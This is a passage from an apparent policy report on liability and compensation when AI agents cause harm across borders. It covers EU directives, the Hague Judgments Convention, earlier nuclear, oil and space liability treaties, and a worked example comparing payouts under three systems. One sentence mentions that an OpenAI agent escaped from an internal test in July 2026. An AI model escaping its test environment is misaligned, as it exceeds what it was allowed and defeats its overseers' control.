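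If the developer is outside the EU, the directive lets the victim also claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative in Europe.

But the directive would not cover much of the harm in the Birch example. Only individuals can claim, so the patients' families could sue but the hospital group could not. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not property or data used only for work. A developer is also not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. That defence would probably protect a company whose agent escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

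EU members must write the directive into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, as Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Countries can therefore be late to implement a binding text that has a fixed deadline.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of the gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for cases in which victims must prove fault, and it would have covered businesses as well as individuals. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and presume that a developer's fault caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It gave formal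 notice of the withdrawal in October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have produced fragmented national rules (quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). If she is right, the objection applies even more strongly to a model law, because countries may rewrite it, whereas EU members must carry out a directive. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split over bringing liability rules back.

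Britain has chosen to rely on existing law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a statement on AI harm. It concluded that English law is flexible enough to deal with such harm, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). The statement may guide judges but doesn't bind them.

In the United States, liability for AI is mostly a matter for state courts and legislatures. California and New York let officials seek fines under their frontier model laws, but neither law gives victims a new right to sue. A separate California law, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims over a chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher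 court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill two senators introduced in September 2025, would resolve that question nationally. It would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States whom victims could serve with a lawsuit.

### The Hague Judgments Convention

If the families win in Birch, they may need a court in Aster to enforce the judgment. The main worldwide treaty on this is the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019). It was drafted by the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental body that writes rules for disputes between people or companies in different countries. The convention requires a court in one participating country to enforce a qualifying judgment from another without reconsidering who was right.

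Judgments on AI accidents may not qualify. A judgment on an accident qualifies if it concerns death, physical injury or damage to tangible property, and if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country of the court, regardless of where the harm occurred. If the developer trained and ran its agent in Aster, a judgment from Birch will probably fail this test, although the families could argue that the agent acted on a computer in Birch. A judgment for a hospital's lost income or corrupted data would fail wherever the agent acted, because neither is tangible property.

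The judgment also qualifies if the developer is based in Birch, agrees to the court's jurisdiction during the case, or argues its defence without objecting to jurisdiction in time. It qualifies too if the claim arose from the work of the developer's branch in Birch, but a subsidiary that is a separate company doesn't count as a branch. A well-advised developer can avoid meeting any of these conditions. Aster's court may also refuse to enforce punitive damages, or any judgment that would infringe Aster's security or sovereignty. A government could plausibly invoke security or sovereignty to protect its leading AI company.

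The convention took effect in September 2023. HCCH (2025) listed 33 parties, including the EU, the 26 member states bound through it, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Uruguay. Kosovo ratified on 30 November 2026 (HCCH, 2026), bringing the total to at least 34. The United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified, and China has not signed. The convention therefore does not help a victim in Europe against a developer whose assets are all in California or Beijing.

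There is also no worldwide treaty on which court should hear such a case. A working group at The Hague has drafted a treaty on parallel lawsuits in different countries. HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026) postpones until 2027 a decision on whether to take the draft further. Governments have asked HCCH only to monitor developments in AI.

### The record of liability treaties

Since 1960 governments have written treaties to compensate foreign victims of several dangerous activities. The results differ enormously.

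| Treaty | Who pays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions (1960 and 1963) | The reactor's operator, then in some cases governments | In force |
| Oil spill conventions (1969 and 1971, later replaced) | The shipowner's insurer, then a fund that oil importers finance | In force, with more than 100 members |
| Space liability convention (1972) | The state that launched the object | In force, with about 100 members |
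| Lugano Convention on environmental damage (1993) | The operator, with no cap | Needs three ratifications and has none |
| Supplementary nuclear compensation convention (1997) | The state where the reactor is, then a shared fund | In force since 2015 |
| Basel liability protocol on hazardous waste (1999) | The exporter, then the disposer | Needs 20 ratifications and has about a dozen |
| Kyiv Protocol on industrial accidents (2003) | The operator | Needs 16 ratifications and has one |

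The nuclear treaties settle all four questions together. Victims don't have to prove fault. They can claim only against the operator (a rule called channelling), and normally only in the country where the accident happened. Other member countries must enforce the judgment. In return, the operator's liability can be capped and expires after a fixed period.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes three tiers of compensation under the Paris Convention and its supplement. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the state where the reactor is located adds €500 million, and the members jointly add €300 million. The protocols that set these amounts were signed in 2004 but took effect only in 2022.

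The 1997 convention was meant to link the Paris and Vienna members with countries in neither group. The state where the accident happens must make available at least 300 million special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account), or a little over $400 million. The members then contribute to a fund, mostly in proportion to their nuclear capacity, and half of the fund is reserved for victims in other countries. The convention took nearly 18 years to enter into force because it needed five members with a large combined nuclear capacity. Japan met that condition when it ratified the convention after the Fukushima disaster.

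Incomplete membership is the main weakness here too. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the original nuclear conventions when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and it paid nothing to other countries. Governments in western Europe compensated their own farmers for contaminated food. Tran notes that China, with its large nuclear industry, is still outside both systems.

The space convention is simpler. A launching state is strictly liable for damage on the ground, even if a private company launched the object, and the victim's government claims on the victim's behalf. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. That is still the best-known claim under the convention, so nobody knows whether a government would pay billions.

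### Why states draft these treaties and do not ratify them

Liability treaties face the same indifferent politicians and hostile companies that stall other treaties, but they also divide countries into likely payers and likely victims. In January 2000 a dam at a Romanian gold works burst and sent cyanide into rivers that flow into Hungary, killing more than a thousand tonnes of fish. The disaster led to the Kyiv Protocol three years later. Twenty-four governments signed it, but the countries that might have to pay were not persuaded to ratify it, and only Hungary has done so.

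A reluctant government still has reason to help draft a treaty, because it can weaken the terms in case the treaty succeeds and show voters that it cares about victims. Ratification is harder. Ministers must change national law on damages and find insurers willing to cover the risk, which is difficult when liability has no limit, as in the Lugano Convention. Several governments also lost interest in that convention because the EU was preparing its own environmental liability law, which it passed in 2004. In the Basel negotiations, poorer countries wanted a permanent compensation fund and the main waste exporters would not pay for one, so neither side had much reason to ratify the result.

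The treaties that succeeded usually benefited the industry in some way. American companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s until Congress limited their liability, and reactor suppliers working abroad still want the protection of channelling, which places liability on the plant's operator. Shipowners could accept strict liability for oil spills because the treaty capped it. Without industry support, even a technical treaty can fail. UNCITRAL's 1991 convention on the liability of transport terminal operators has only four of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force.

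AI companies may want a similar bargain. The Paris Declaration recognises that the law should clarify who is responsible for damage across borders, partly to give companies legal certainty. Copying the nuclear treaties would be hard, though, because a reactor has one operator, while one company may train an AI model, another may adapt it and a third may put it in a hospital. Tran points out that the third may be a small firm that could never pay for a disaster. If governments paid instead, the companies would keep their profits and leave the public to bear the losses.

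### One claim under three systems

Suppose an AI agent from Aster causes €500 million of damage in Birch. Everyone accepts that the agent caused it. The developer is a small company with €150 million in assets, of which €30 million is in Birch, and it carries insurance only if the law requires it.

**Divergent laws.** Birch has strict liability, and its court awards the full €500 million to patients and businesses. The victims seize the €30 million in Birch. Aster's courts will not enforce the judgment, so the victims sue again there, where they must prove negligence. If they have a 25% chance of winning the remaining €120 million, that suit is worth €30 million on average, which brings their expected total to €60 million.

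Both countries have enacted a **common model law** that imposes strict liability, requires €200 million of insurance and allows foreign victims to claim. Aster still won't enforce Birch's judgment, but the victims no longer have to prove negligence in Aster, and their chance of winning there rises to 80%. They could still lose if the court declined the case or accepted some other defence. There is now €320 million to claim in Aster, so the expected total is 30 + 0.8 × 320, or €286 million.

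Under a treaty with a capped fund, the developer's insurer pays the first €200 million and a fund pays up to €200 million more. One court handles every claim, and nobody can sue for anything above the cap. The victims receive €400 million, or 80% of their €500 million loss.

The treaty is clearly best for a small developer, but the result changes if the developer is rich. The table gives expected payments in millions of euros, where the rich developer has €50 billion in Aster and the same €30 million in Birch.

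| System | Small developer, damage of 500 | Rich developer, damage of 500 | Rich developer, damage of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent laws | 60 | 148 | 1,273 |
| Common model law | 286 | 406 | 4,006 |
| Treaty with a capped fund | 400 | 400 | 400 |

These figures leave out legal fees and years of delay, and including them would make the treaty look better. Even so, when a rich developer causes a very large loss, victims lose far more from the cap than they gain from the fund, so they would do better under divergent laws. This matters because most companies that build frontier models are rich, and the losses people fear are very large.

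Raising the cap helps up to a point. With the limits of the Paris nuclear convention, the first layer alone would cover the whole €500 million, but all three layers together would pay only €1.5 billion of a €5 billion loss. Governments could instead cap the fund and leave the developer's own liability unlimited. The fund would then pay quickly, and the treaty would oblige Aster to enforce a judgment for the rest. That would be better for victims, but it would remove the limit on liability that persuaded other industries to support such treaties.

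Aster's government has its own reason to hesitate to ratify. If members paid into the fund in proportion to their computing power and Aster had 70% of the total, Aster would contribute €140 million towards the damage in Birch. Ratifying would be easier if AI companies paid the levy, as importers pay the oil levy.

EU law would also prevent member countries from accepting a cap on liability for AI. The Product Liability Directive forbids national law from limiting what a company owes to an injured person. It makes an exception for nuclear accidents that international conventions cover, and the EU would have to add a similar one for AI.
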